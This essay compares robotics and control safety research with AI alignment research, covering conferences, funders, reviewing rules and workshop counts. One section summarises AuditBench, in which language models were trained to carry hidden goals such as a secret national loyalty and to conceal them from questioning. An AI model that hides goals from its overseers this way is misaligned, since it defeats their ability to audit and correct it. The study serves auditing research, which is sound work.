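# Venues, funders and career incentives that keep robotics safety and alignment research apart

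## What are the two research communities, and how separate are they?

Robotics safety and alignment researchers both try to keep automated systems from doing harm. Robotics safety researchers study robots and other controlled machines, and usually try to make them meet stated limits on their behaviour. They draw heavily on control theory, the engineering discipline of designing rules for steering a physical system and proving how the system will behave under them. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue what people intend. Their field is younger, and most of its recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

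Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) describes two groups that both called their subject "AI safety". One was made up of safety engineers, who set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them. The other was concerned with AI more capable than humans. Ward had worked at York on assurance for autonomous systems before moving to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values. Ward thought each community could learn from the other, and researchers were still publishing similar appeals in 2026.

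### A drone and a language model

For decades, engineers usually made factory robots safe by putting them in cages. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes how they wrote a fixed program, locked the robot behind metal and let it repeat its task. A drone flying among trees has no cage, so researchers have to build the limits into its software. One common way is a safety filter, which checks each action the robot's controller proposes and changes the action if it would take the robot outside a set of states known to be safe.

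Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter for a four-rotor drone. For each round obstacle they define a number, h, equal to the squared distance from the drone to the obstacle's centre minus the square of the obstacle's radius. The drone is safe as long as h stays at or above zero. In the simplest version of the method, the filter requires that h never shrink faster than a fixed multiple of its current value:

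dh/dt ≥ −k·h

This constraint allows almost any action far from the obstacle but no further approach at its surface, where h is zero. Control theorists call a function used this way a control barrier function.

A drone is harder to handle because its rotors do not set its position directly. Torque turns the body, the tilt redirects the thrust, the thrust changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the position. Torque therefore appears in the equations only after position is differentiated four times, and Liu and colleagues extend the safety condition through all four derivatives. The onboard computer runs the filter 250 times a second. Each time, it takes the thrust and torques that the ordinary controller requested and finds the closest values that satisfy the condition for every obstacle at once.

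In 300 simulated obstacle courses, the drone never hit anything. It reached its goal in 261 of them and got stuck in the other 39, hovering at the edge of an obstacle with no permitted way forward. Three real flights among nine obstacles also ended without a collision. However, the guarantee depends on accurate information about where the drone and the obstacles are. In the real flights, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and the researchers had entered the position of every obstacle beforehand.

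An alignment researcher might spend the same months trying to find out whether a language model pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. Nobody can write down an h for that. An earlier difficulty is that a researcher who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model has no such goal or the search missed it. To get around this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of language models to each show one of 14 known unwanted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of arguing against AI regulation. They then trained each version not to disclose its behaviour when questioned. A second language model, the investigator, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its unwanted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

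The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used another model to write many text openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. On those models, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs with this tool, even after the tougher of two kinds of training against disclosure. The gain was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and the tougher training largely eliminated it.

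One group reports a proof and flights, while the other reports a detection rate. More generally, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), writing on large general-purpose AI models mostly treats safety as a property of the model itself, instilled by training and measured by tests. Roboticists more often separate the capable component from the one that guarantees safety, and let the second override the first.

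### Neither side is a single community

Control and robotics are themselves two overlapping communities, each with its own societies, journals and conferences. *The people behind feedback and machines* (Nasir, 2026) lists about a hundred leading scholars in each field. Ten people are on both lists, out of 193 in all. Theory features in the profiles of 83 of the 100 control scholars and 41 of the 102 robotics entries, while hardware and systems work features in 13 of the control profiles and 59 of the robotics ones. The lists rest on one author's scores, which give the most weight to benefit to humanity, and the places near the cut-off are close to ties. The overlap is probably larger than ten, because Nasir scored six more people in both fields who missed one list or both.

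According to Nasir's history, control and robotics were close in the 1980s, drifted apart from the mid-1990s as robotics turned to perception and machine learning, and are now coming back together over how to certify machines that learn. The drone filter belongs to both fields, since its mathematics comes from control and four of its five authors work in a robotics department.

Alignment research is also divided. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several aims that share the name, including preventing an AI takeover and getting models to show sound social judgement, and recommends that conferences recruit separate pools of reviewers for them. A drone engineer looking for alignment collaborators would first need to find out which of these aims each group pursues.

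### The subjects have started to overlap

Ten years ago, the two fields had little reason to overlap, because making a robot arm safe had little to do with making a superintelligence well-intentioned. That changed with robot foundation models, which are large general models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes one popular way to build them. Developers take a model already trained on images and text, reassign its least-used output symbols to represent movements, and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. The resulting model has much in common with chatbots, quite possibly including their faults.

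Some robotics papers now use terms from alignment research. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment as robot behaviour that violates the values of society or the people affected, even when the user means well. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that a model's learned refusals do not always carry over when the same model controls a robot, which suggests that alignment training in text is not enough for robots. The samples were small and each task had a single wording, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues from the robotics side that even a well-aligned model will sometimes meet a situation its training did not cover, and that something outside the model must then be able to stop the robot's movement.

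If both arguments are right, each community has part of what a household robot would need. That is a reason to expect them to collaborate, but it doesn't show that they aren't collaborating.

### What "apart" means

Two research communities can be separate in four ways, each of which can be observed on its own. They may present their work in different venues (conferences, workshops, journals or forums), draw on different funders, work for different employers, or share few authors, so that papers with names from both communities are rare.

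The two examples above fit the pattern on employers. The drone paper comes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Nanyang Technological University. *AuditBench* comes from the AI company Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the University of Freiburg and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors.

The four signs can conflict, however. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots run by foundation models need safeguards that take account of context, because pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it on a hand is not. Penn Engineering's announcement of the paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), criticizes alignment efforts for focusing almost entirely on chatbots. The paper's authors include engineers at Penn and a researcher at Oxford. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Coefficient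 Giving, a philanthropic funder of alignment research, each provided part of its funding. That funding seems to link the two communities, but the paper was published in a robotics journal, *Science Robotics*.

### What researchers have counted

The most careful count of this kind concerns a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, where "ethics" covers topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers that merely mentioned the terms, which left 6,442. They labelled each paper, and then each author, as safety, ethics or mixed according to which keywords appeared. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with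 at least two papers, linking co-authors.

In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community. Roytburg and Miller found that this share was higher than in networks with shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Still, 51% of the authors are labeled mixed, which fits poorly with the "schism" the paper describes.

They also state in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the two communities. This claim needs more caution. The corresponding table counts authors, not papers, and shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. With the labels shuffled at random, the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people co-authoring with many others rather than from the divide between the communities.

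A third measure is the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. It is 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. But the appendix to Roytburg and Miller's preprint gives 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

None of the twelve conferences is a robotics or control conference, so the study provides no evidence about robotics. Its method is useful here, but limited. Roytburg and Miller conclude from the overlap in topics that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. A co-authorship count cannot establish that, because it would look much the same if the two groups preferred different problems.

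No comparable count for robotics safety and alignment appears to exist. The nearest attempts stop short of the line or blur it:

- *What holds AI safety together?* maps 1,815 authors of 200 AI safety papers and finds over 95% of them in one connected network. Its compilers chose the papers by hand, partly from alignment reading lists, and included no robotics group for comparison.
- CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a policy institute at Georgetown University, groups papers by citation. Some of what it filed under "reward learning", where a system learns its objective instead of receiving one, turned out to be robotics work unrelated to deep learning, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted in a summary.
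- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms used in peer-reviewed AI safety papers. One of its four clusters is the safe control of agents under constraints, which is very close to control theory.

The last two show why a count would be hard to do well. A broad definition of AI safety includes part of control theory, which narrows the gap from the start, while a narrow definition based on what alignment researchers read may make the gap wide by construction. Roytburg and Miller have released their code, so somebody could rerun the analysis with robotics conferences added, but conference proceedings would miss the forum posts and most of the workshop papers in which alignment researchers also publish.

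### What an incentive explanation claims

If the two communities are as separate as their members think, incentives might explain why. On this explanation, researchers who wanted to work in both would lose papers, grants or jobs by doing so. For example, a doctoral student in control might spend a year testing whether the language model inside a robot conceals a goal. A control conference might reject the result because it has no theorem, the laboratory's grant might not cover the work, and a hiring committee might not know how to judge it. The explanation holds only if these penalties are real and are what keeps researchers from working in both communities. It would not apply to a student who stays in control because the question seems dull or irrelevant to robots.

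The Physical AI Safety Institute comes close to arguing that venues, funders and career incentives keep robotics safety and alignment research apart. It says the big robotics conferences focus almost entirely on what robots can do, and that "safety" there usually means avoiding collisions and limiting force. It reports that companies building robot foundation models and humanoid robots have raised over $18.7 billion, while dedicated funding for the safety of such models "rounds to zero". It also says that robotics has no equivalent of MATS, so people with suitable training go to work on making robots more capable even when they are interested in safety.

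This account is informed, since it comes from people who have published on the inner workings of robot foundation models at a robotics conference. But it also promotes the institute, which launched in 2026 to supply the missing workshops and fellowships and asks readers for donations. Its funding claim is a little too strong, given that DARPA and the US National Science Foundation both supported Robey and colleagues. It also lists an obstacle that isn't an incentive. Work on these models usually requires a robot or a good simulator, along with a lot of computing power, and changes in reviewing and hiring wouldn't remove that requirement.

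## Where does each community meet and publish?

The Physical AI Safety Institute's complaint about robotics conferences is easier to check than its claims about money or talent, because conferences publish their programmes. Control and robotics researchers meet at annual conferences, the largest of which belong to professional societies and go back decades. Alignment researchers rely more on a website and on small meetings held around the same time as machine-learning conferences. They also gained a journal in 2026.

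### Control and robotics conferences

Control engineers organised first. Nasir dates the International Federation of Automatic Control to 1957 and the journal *Automatica* to 1963. Robotics researchers built separate institutions in the 1980s, beginning with the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 1982. The two fields have shared journals only since about 2016.

The main control conference is the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC). This year's meeting is the 65th, which puts the first in the early 1960s. The IEEE Control Systems Society, part of the international engineers' association IEEE, will hold it in Honolulu from 15 to 18 December 2026, with workshops on the 14th. Robots are only one of its subjects. IEEE CDC also lists workshops on traffic signals, satellites and the load that AI data centres place on power grids. The organisers of another workshop want AI to become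 as rigorous as robust control, the branch of control theory that guarantees a controller will work even when its model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

The International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), which began in 1984, is the main conference of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. It is also partly a trade fair. Kongres Magazine (2026) reported that the June 2026 conference in Vienna had 196 exhibitors and nearly 9,000 participants, up from 6,200 participants the year before.

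Published counts of ICRA 2026 papers differ. After the deadline, ICRA thanked authors for 5,088 submissions. *Paper Explorer*, a searchable index of the conference, cites an official announcement of 4,947 submissions and 1,882 acceptances, or 38%. USC Viterbi's *USC @ ICRA 2026* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 35%, apparently by dividing a rounded 1,800 acceptances by 5,088. The 38% figure is probably more accurate because it comes with exact counts. The other 141 submissions may have been withdrawn or returned without review. Researchers also presented about 1,000 journal papers.

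Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) is much smaller. Gaurav Sukhatme of the University of Southern California co-founded it in 2004, and it first met in 2005. *USC Advances Humanoid Robotics, Robot Learning and 3D Manipulation at RSS 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 32% for the July 2026 meeting in Sydney and a record attendance of nearly 1,300 in 2025. Talks are held in a single track, according to the RSS *Call for Participation*. A researcher who works on grasping is therefore more likely to hear a talk on safety there than at ICRA.

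The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) began in 2017, and its stated purpose is to bring robotics and machine-learning researchers together. It suits work on robot foundation models. CoRL accepted 263 papers in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *CORL 2025 Venue Overview*. The 2026 conference was in Austin from 9 to 12 November. Its organisers limited every workshop to half a day and, in CoRL's *Call for Workshops* (2026), asked for collaborative discussion instead of back-to-back talks.

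Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) is the youngest of the five, and held its eighth annual meeting in Los Angeles in June 2026. It aims to join machine learning to control theory, which has traditionally started from an explicit model of the machine. The 2026 proceedings, PMLR's *Annual Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference* (2026), contain 106 papers. ML Anthology's *L4DC 2023* lists 114, so the conference has not grown lately. In L4DC's *8th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* (2026), the organisers ask participants not to concentrate on the flaws in each other's work, because people who feel attacked may retreat into their own fields.

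### Where alignment researchers meet

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote, in a passage the EA Forum reproduces, that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum seemed to offer faster and more comprehensive review. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the site replaced an earlier forum from about 2015 and opened under its present name on 29 October 2018. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, an older discussion site with a wider range of subjects. Even the Physical AI Safety Institute, which was trying to recruit roboticists, posted its case on LessWrong to reach alignment researchers.

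The best-known series of in-person alignment meetings is the Alignment Workshop, run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022. One took place in San Diego on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences (*San Diego Alignment Workshop*). FAR.AI reports that over 300 researchers came (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*). In 2026 it held a workshop in London in March, with more than 200 people according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, and another in Seoul on 6 July, with nearly 200 according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. The Seoul workshop coincided with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

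These workshops are about a thirtieth the size of ICRA, but that comparison exaggerates the difference between the communities. A researcher who flies to San Diego for FAR.AI's workshop can stay for NeurIPS, where the formal publication happens. This scheduling makes the workshop cheap to attend for people already going to a machine-learning conference, but a control engineer would have to make a special trip.

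Some alignment meetings are part of official conference programmes, such as the ICML 2026 workshop *Pluralistic Alignment*, on how to align AI with people whose values conflict. Two newer conferences focus on safety. The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) first met in Tokyo in 2024, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in 2025. IASEAI has already published work based on control theory. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 paper from the IASEAI proceedings in which Ravi Pandya and colleagues apply the theory to guardrails for generative AI.

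The 2018 decision against a journal did not last. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of the new *Alignment Journal* complain that workshops are expensive to attend and filter poorly for quality, and that expert feedback on forums goes mostly to the most popular work. In September 2026 they announced eight senior editors and seven advisers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is archival, so its papers count as formally published and cannot appear in another journal or conference.

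The Alignment Journal might publish work by a control theorist. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* lists topics the editors would especially like to see connected with alignment, including dynamical systems, game theory and decisions under uncertainty. Control theory and robotics are not on the list, though the editors call the list suggestive. One senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, is a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford and a Fellow of IEEE, the association that sponsors both CDC and ICRA.

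### Counting the 2026 workshops

A workshop takes place only if several researchers propose a half day or more on one subject and a committee agrees, so a list of workshops is a rough guide to what a community wants to discuss. The counts below come from the official lists of NeurIPS (2026), ICRA's *Workshops & Tutorials*, Robotics: Science and Systems, CoRL and CDC.

A workshop counts under "robots" if its title contains "robot", "embodied" or "physical AI", under "safety" if it contains any form of "safe", and under "alignment" if it contains any form of "align". For CDC, the rule applies to the opening lines of each workshop's description instead of its title. The count leaves out ICRA's four tutorials.

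| 2026 programme | Workshops | Robots | Safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 102 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| IEEE CDC | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| ICRA | 70 | all | 3 | 0 |
| Robotics: Science and Systems | 32 | all | 4 | 0 |
| CoRL | 18 | all | 0 | 0 |

The NeurIPS row lists more workshops on robots than on safety and alignment combined, which may surprise anyone who thinks of NeurIPS as an alignment venue. One of the two alignment titles concerns personalised memory for AI systems, and the other is "Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems". One of the two safety titles concerns children, and the other is "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond".

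The rule undercounts alignment research because much of it goes by other names. At least four more NeurIPS workshops cover closely related topics: the security of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), interpreting the behaviour of AI agents, and verifying those agents. Including them would bring the total for safety and alignment to eight, compared with seven for robots. Any such count would still omit FAR.AI's workshops, because they are not part of the NeurIPS or ICML programme.

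The two communities could also meet at NeurIPS. The conference has three sites this year, and six of its seven robot workshops are in Sydney, as are "Agents in the Wild" and the interpretability workshop. But the robot workshops are about learning, spatial reasoning and world models (which predict the results of a robot's actions), and none has "safe" in its title. An alignment researcher in Sydney could easily find roboticists to talk to, but most of them would be working on making robots more capable.

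### Are robotics conferences only about capabilities?

The Physical AI Safety Institute's claim that capabilities dominate at CoRL, RSS, ICRA and IROS is roughly right, judging by workshop titles at the first three (IROS is not in the tally). Seven of their 120 workshop titles, or about 6%, mention safety. Adding titles about ethics, uncertainty, resilience, robustness or failure recovery doubles the total to 14, although failure recovery is arguably a capability.

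However, NeurIPS scores only 4% on safety and alignment together, and alignment researchers publish there regularly. A low percentage is therefore weak evidence that a conference neglects safety. It is also unclear whether the low numbers reflect what researchers proposed or what organizers accepted. ICRA received 153 workshop proposals and accepted 74 workshops and tutorials, close to half. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%. A safety workshop proposal seems to have had better odds at ICRA, so the small number there may mean that few people proposed one. The accepted list is not enough to confirm this because it omits rejected proposals.

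The claim fits CoRL best of the three conferences, with no safety titles among 18, and RSS worst, with four among 32. The institute did advertise its own safety workshop for CoRL's workshop day, with Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026* inviting papers on interpretability and alignment for robot foundation models, but CoRL's *Accepted Workshops* does not list it.

ICRA's three safety titles, on aerial robots, safe interaction and soft medical robots, mostly fit the institute's description of robot safety as collision avoidance and force limits. Two of RSS's safety titles do not. One is about what "safe" should mean for generalist robots, a question the paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* also addresses. The other compares ways of making embodied foundation models trustworthy. Both concern the kind of robot the institute worries about, and both were on the official programme in July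 2026.

A larger problem is that the institute's list includes no control conferences, where much of the research on safety filters appears. In the L4DC proceedings, 13 of 106 paper titles contain a form of "safe", and three of those mention safety filters or filtering. Several other papers concern verification, reachability (which states a system can get into) or control barrier functions without using the word in their titles. One of the 13 tests whether language models can help verify the safety of a physical system. The 12% share is twice that among workshop titles at the three robotics conferences, though paper and workshop titles are not strictly comparable.

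At CDC, one of the two safety workshops covers verifying that self-driving cars and drones stay within their constraints. Two other workshops deal with AI more directly, one on the reliability and controllability of generative AI and the other on language models that make decisions in deployed systems. The tally excludes both because their opening lines don't contain "safe" or "align". An alignment researcher scanning for familiar words would probably miss them too.

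### Who organises and who speaks

The people who run the control and robotics meetings overlap. Sukhatme, who co-founded RSS, also edited the 2026 L4DC proceedings. At least seven organisers of this year's CDC workshops have papers in those proceedings, including Somil Bansal, Dimitra Panagou and Aaron Ames. Ames is also one of the ten people on both of Nasir's lists. Most of the workshop organisers with a listed affiliation work at universities, and none lists an AI company. The others work at a US national laboratory or the research arms of Mitsubishi Electric and the aerospace company RTX.

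AI companies are prominent at FAR.AI's workshops. The five-member programme committee in San Diego included a researcher from OpenAI and one with posts at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from universities and nonprofits. None of the 31 talks listed, excluding the opening remarks, mentions robots in its title. One has "AI Control" in its title, but in alignment research that phrase refers to safeguards meant to work even if the AI is trying to get around them. No named organiser of a CDC workshop was among the San Diego speakers.

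Matching names on two programmes is a crude test, because a researcher could attend the other community's meetings for years without appearing on either list. Still, the Seoul workshop suggests that the gap does some harm. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton argued there that AI developers should learn from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers certify a system on several measures and never on a single accuracy score. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wanted AI systems built from parts that developers can test separately, with safety properties stated in advance. Safety engineers have long worked in much this way, but at the workshop AI researchers made the case for these methods, to an audience that FAR.AI describes as people from AI companies, academia, government and safety organisations.

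The dates allow researchers to attend both NeurIPS and CDC this year. The NeurIPS workshops end in Sydney on 12 December and in Paris and Atlanta on 13 December, and the CDC workshops begin in Honolulu on 14 December. Someone leaving Atlanta would have one night to reach Honolulu.

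## What do reviewers in each community accept as a result?

Someone who attends both NeurIPS and CDC still has to satisfy the reviewers at each. The venues' published instructions vary widely in detail. CoRL's organisers give examples of papers to reject, while CDC's author page contains hardly any criteria. There is much less evidence about how reviewers use these instructions.

### Robotics conferences

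CoRL has the most explicit scope test. Under its 2026 reviewer instructions, a paper can qualify by its intent if it explicitly addresses a learning question for physical robots. It can also qualify by its outcome if it evaluates its learning method mainly on physical robots or, in some cases, in realistic simulation. If a paper does neither, the programme chairs and senior area chairs can reject it without a full review, but only if they all agree.

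The organisers list examples of papers that fail. A robot controller that engineers design and tune by hand counts as "no learning". A generic reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, counts as "no robotics", and so does a general result about how much data a learner needs.

They also treat a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works in only one simulator as a grey area. They answer "yes" for CARLA, a driving simulator, and "no" for the running cheetah and humanoid figures in the physics simulator MuJoCo, but add that such a paper satisfies the intent test and that reviewers will decide whether it is relevant. The "no" therefore seems to be a warning to authors rather than an automatic rejection.

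CoRL's 2026 wording mostly moved an existing exception into the main rule. The 2025 rule was worded more strictly. To qualify by outcome, authors had to "test the proposed learning solution on physical robots", with no mention of simulation. But CoRL's instructions for that year already contained the same exception for CARLA.

A paper within scope still needs convincing evidence. For methods meant for physical robots, CoRL's organisers call tests on real hardware the strongest evidence, followed by showing that something learned in simulation works on a real robot. They want reviewers to doubt strong real-world claims that rest on simulation alone. They also welcome theory and accept simulation where it is the right way to test the idea. CoRL does not strictly require a robot, which helps newcomers who cannot afford one.

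Reviewers should ideally have at least three first-author papers at major robotics and machine-learning venues. The venues given as examples include NeurIPS and ICML, so an alignment researcher with papers at those conferences could qualify. Forums and workshops are not among the examples.

In 2026 CoRL also introduced first-round rejection, which lets senior chairs reject a paper before its authors reply if neither the area chair nor any reviewer gives it at least a "weak accept". This probably hurts unfamiliar kinds of work most, because their authors have the most to explain.

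ICRA has a much wider scope. According to its *Important Information on Technical Papers*, it covers all areas of robotics research, and authors check whether a paper fits by looking for at least three suitable keywords on a list. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society requires at least two reviews of each paper, each at least 1,200 characters (roughly 200 words) long. Reviewers grade papers from A, for the best, to D, for work that is trivial, wrong or already known. A separate grade, U, is for unsuitable papers, such as those that are out of scope or incomplete. The grade descriptions mention neither hardware nor proofs, so reviewers must decide how much each should count.

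### RSS separates the method from the results

Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) is changing its process for the 2027 conference. RSS (2025) set a single paper deadline of 30 January for the 2026 meeting. Under an earlier version of RSS's *Review Process*, authors could send their reviewers a one-page response but could not submit a revised paper at that stage.

The *Call for Papers* for the new RSS has authors first submit up to five pages of content and a page of references. The problem, hypotheses and method must be complete, but the organisers expect the experiments to be missing or preliminary. Reviewers judge the hypothesis and the method. If they like the paper, the area chair lists the clarifications and experiments it still needs, the authors respond, and the chair turns the list into an "Extension Charter". The authors then have seven weeks, from 26 February to 16 April 2027,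 to carry out the charter and write the full paper. The programme committee checks that they followed the charter and learned something of scientific value.

The committee will not reject a paper because its experiments gave a negative result. Rigorously showing that a hypothesis is false counts as a contribution if the authors draw some insight from it. This could help safety researchers, who often need to report that a safeguard failed. It also reduces the risk of spending months on robot experiments for a paper whose basic idea the reviewers dislike.

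The first submissions were due on 4 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how reviewers will apply the rules. The term "scientific value" leaves them plenty of discretion. A charter could also require robot experiments that a team without a robot cannot finish in seven weeks.

### Do control reviewers require a theorem?

CDC's *Author Instructions* limit papers to eight pages for review and leave the decision to the programme committee. They do not require a theorem, though people outside control theory might assume that its conferences do.

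Authors can submit a manuscript to *IEEE Control Systems Letters* and ask for CDC to consider it too. The journal's reviewers assess it, and CDC's committee uses their reports to make its own decision. According to the journal's *Author Information*, proofs of the main results should appear in the paper itself, which can be no longer than six pages including references. Authors may use a public archive only for minor results or long but inessential steps of a proof. Before review, the editors screen out papers, even those with correct proofs, that they consider insufficiently novel, significant or interesting to the journal's readers, and their decision is final.

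Taken literally, the rule on proofs says where to put them, and a paper without a theorem does not break it. Other control journals differ in how much theory they want:

- The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Transactions on Automatic Control* publishes work on the theoretical foundations of the field, though an application can motivate it.
- IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems' *Guideline For Reviewers* allows both rigorous theory and applications with substantial novelty in their modelling or methods.
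- IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology accepts experimental results from a new method, and even descriptions of areas where nobody has applied control engineering before. Its editors want reviewers to ask above all whether a paper contains new information of interest to control engineers.

A control researcher with good experiments and no theorem therefore has somewhere to publish. But all these journals expect the work to concern control or network systems, so an experiment on a chatbot may not qualify.

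### What NeurIPS asks for

NeurIPS reviewers judge main-track papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Different kinds of work meet these criteria in different ways, so authors choose one of five contribution types. Most choose "General". The mathematics in a "Theory" paper has to be sound, but reviewers should not penalise a lack of experiments. A "Use-Inspired" paper has to address a real need outside the NeurIPS community and explain it to readers who know machine learning but not the application.

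The remaining two types have a higher bar. "Concept & Feasibility" is for highly original ideas too large to validate in one paper, though the paper's claims still need strong support. "Negative Results" papers must be surprising and change how researchers think about an important question. RSS's new rule is less strict, because it requires only a rigorous test and some insight.

NeurIPS also has a track for evaluations and datasets, where it tells reviewers that exposing a failure can be as original as inventing a method. It also says that a new benchmark or metric does not have to come with a system that beats earlier ones. This suits the many alignment papers, such as *AuditBench*, whose main result is a measurement.

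The two communities also handle proofs differently. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors get nine pages for the main text and can put proofs in an appendix that does not count towards the limit. Reviewers of theory papers don't have to verify every line, but they should check the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the result. At *IEEE Control Systems Letters*, the main proofs share the six pages with everything else.

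### Votes and comments

The AI Alignment Forum has no referees in the usual sense. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a 2021 guide to the site, its operators describe "distributed rating of quality" as the site's form of peer review. They welcome anything related to alignment that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab.

Readers vote on posts and comments, which produces a score called karma. According to AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, LessWrong displays one score that combines votes from both sites and another that counts only Alignment Forum members' votes. The Alignment Forum displays only the second. LessWrong's developers also introduced a way to vote separately on whether a comment deserves attention and whether it is right. In the version the EA Forum adopted, agreement votes do not affect karma or the order of comments.

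A high score therefore shows that readers thought a post was worth reading, even if nobody checked its argument. The comments may show that someone did.

The AI Alignment Forum does control who can post directly. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could publish without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Moderators review everyone else's submissions, as described in *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*. They decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence reason for any rejection. The post appears on LessWrong either way, so a rejected author still has readers.

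### An illustration: a monitor with no theorem and no robot

Suppose a researcher trains a simulated agent to reach a coin in a small maze. The coin is always in the top-right corner during training, so the agent may learn to go to that corner instead of the coin. The researcher builds a monitor that reads the agent's internal activity and raises an alarm when the agent is heading for the corner regardless of where the coin is. The monitor works well in the maze, but the researcher has no proof that it would work elsewhere and has never tried it on a robot.

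This work is clearly welcome on the Alignment Forum. The *Alignment Journal* is plausible too, since its founders announced in Alignment Journal updates that it would initially focus on foundational research. At NeurIPS, the author would probably submit it as a General paper, and reviewers would ask whether anyone is likely to build on a result from one maze. The evaluations track might be easier if the author turned the maze into a public test for comparing monitors. If the main contribution were reusable software, the author would have to release the code with the submission.

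CoRL's chairs could reject the paper as written, because it concerns agents in general and resembles the "no robotics" examples. Rewriting it around a question about robots, such as how to tell whether a household robot has learned the wrong goal, should satisfy the intent test. Reviewers would still have to decide whether a maze experiment is relevant to real robots, and the comment about MuJoCo suggests that many would decide it isn't.

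ICRA reviewers could give the original version a U for being out of scope. RSS reviewers might be more open to the rewritten version, because the first stage is about the hypothesis and method, but the area chair could then ask for a test on a robot.

Control venues are probably the hardest places to publish the monitor. No written rule excludes it for lacking a theorem, but the editors of *IEEE Control Systems Letters* could decide that it would not interest their readers. *Transactions on Control Systems Technology* accepts new ideas for real-time control architectures, and a monitor that stops a machine could be one, but the author would first need to connect it to an actual control system.

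### The reverse: a proved safety filter on a drone

Suppose an engineer has a drone filter like the one Liu and colleagues flew, with a proof, simulated trials and a few real flights. The system uses no learning.

This paper suits *IEEE Control Systems Letters* and CDC if the proof is new enough and fits in six pages. It also suits ICRA and RSS. The main difficulty at RSS is space, because the engineer has five pages for the problem, the method and any proof, and first-stage reviewers will not look at appendices.

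CoRL, however, could reject the filter paper immediately, because its listed grounds for rejection include controllers designed by hand without learning. The real flights do not help, because the outcome test applies only to learning methods. The monitor paper as written does not fit CoRL either, because it involves learning but no robot.

A paper that combined the monitor and the filter would fit CoRL well. For example, the monitor could track a learned robot controller and signal when the filter should take over. CoRL's scope rules thus somewhat encourage the kind of collaboration that is supposed to be missing, but only among people with access to both kinds of expertise.

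The engineer could submit the filter to NeurIPS as a Theory paper, where the flights would be optional, or as a Use-Inspired paper, which would have to explain the drone problem to machine-learning readers and offer them a general lesson about methods. The reviewing guidelines have no equivalent of CoRL's "no learning" rule, but they ask whether the results matter to the NeurIPS community. Reviewers could easily decide that results from a filter with no learned component do not.

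The Alignment Forum's moderators would probably reject a post about avoiding trees. A post on whether the same mathematics could constrain an AI agent would suit the forum much better, but the engineer would have to write it separately and could not count it as a formal publication.

Judging by the written rules, subject matter is a bigger obstacle than the type of evidence. Several robotics and control venues accept work without a theorem, and NeurIPS accepts theory without experiments. Researchers from either community would have the most trouble showing that their problem belongs to the other.

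### What reviewers are reported to do

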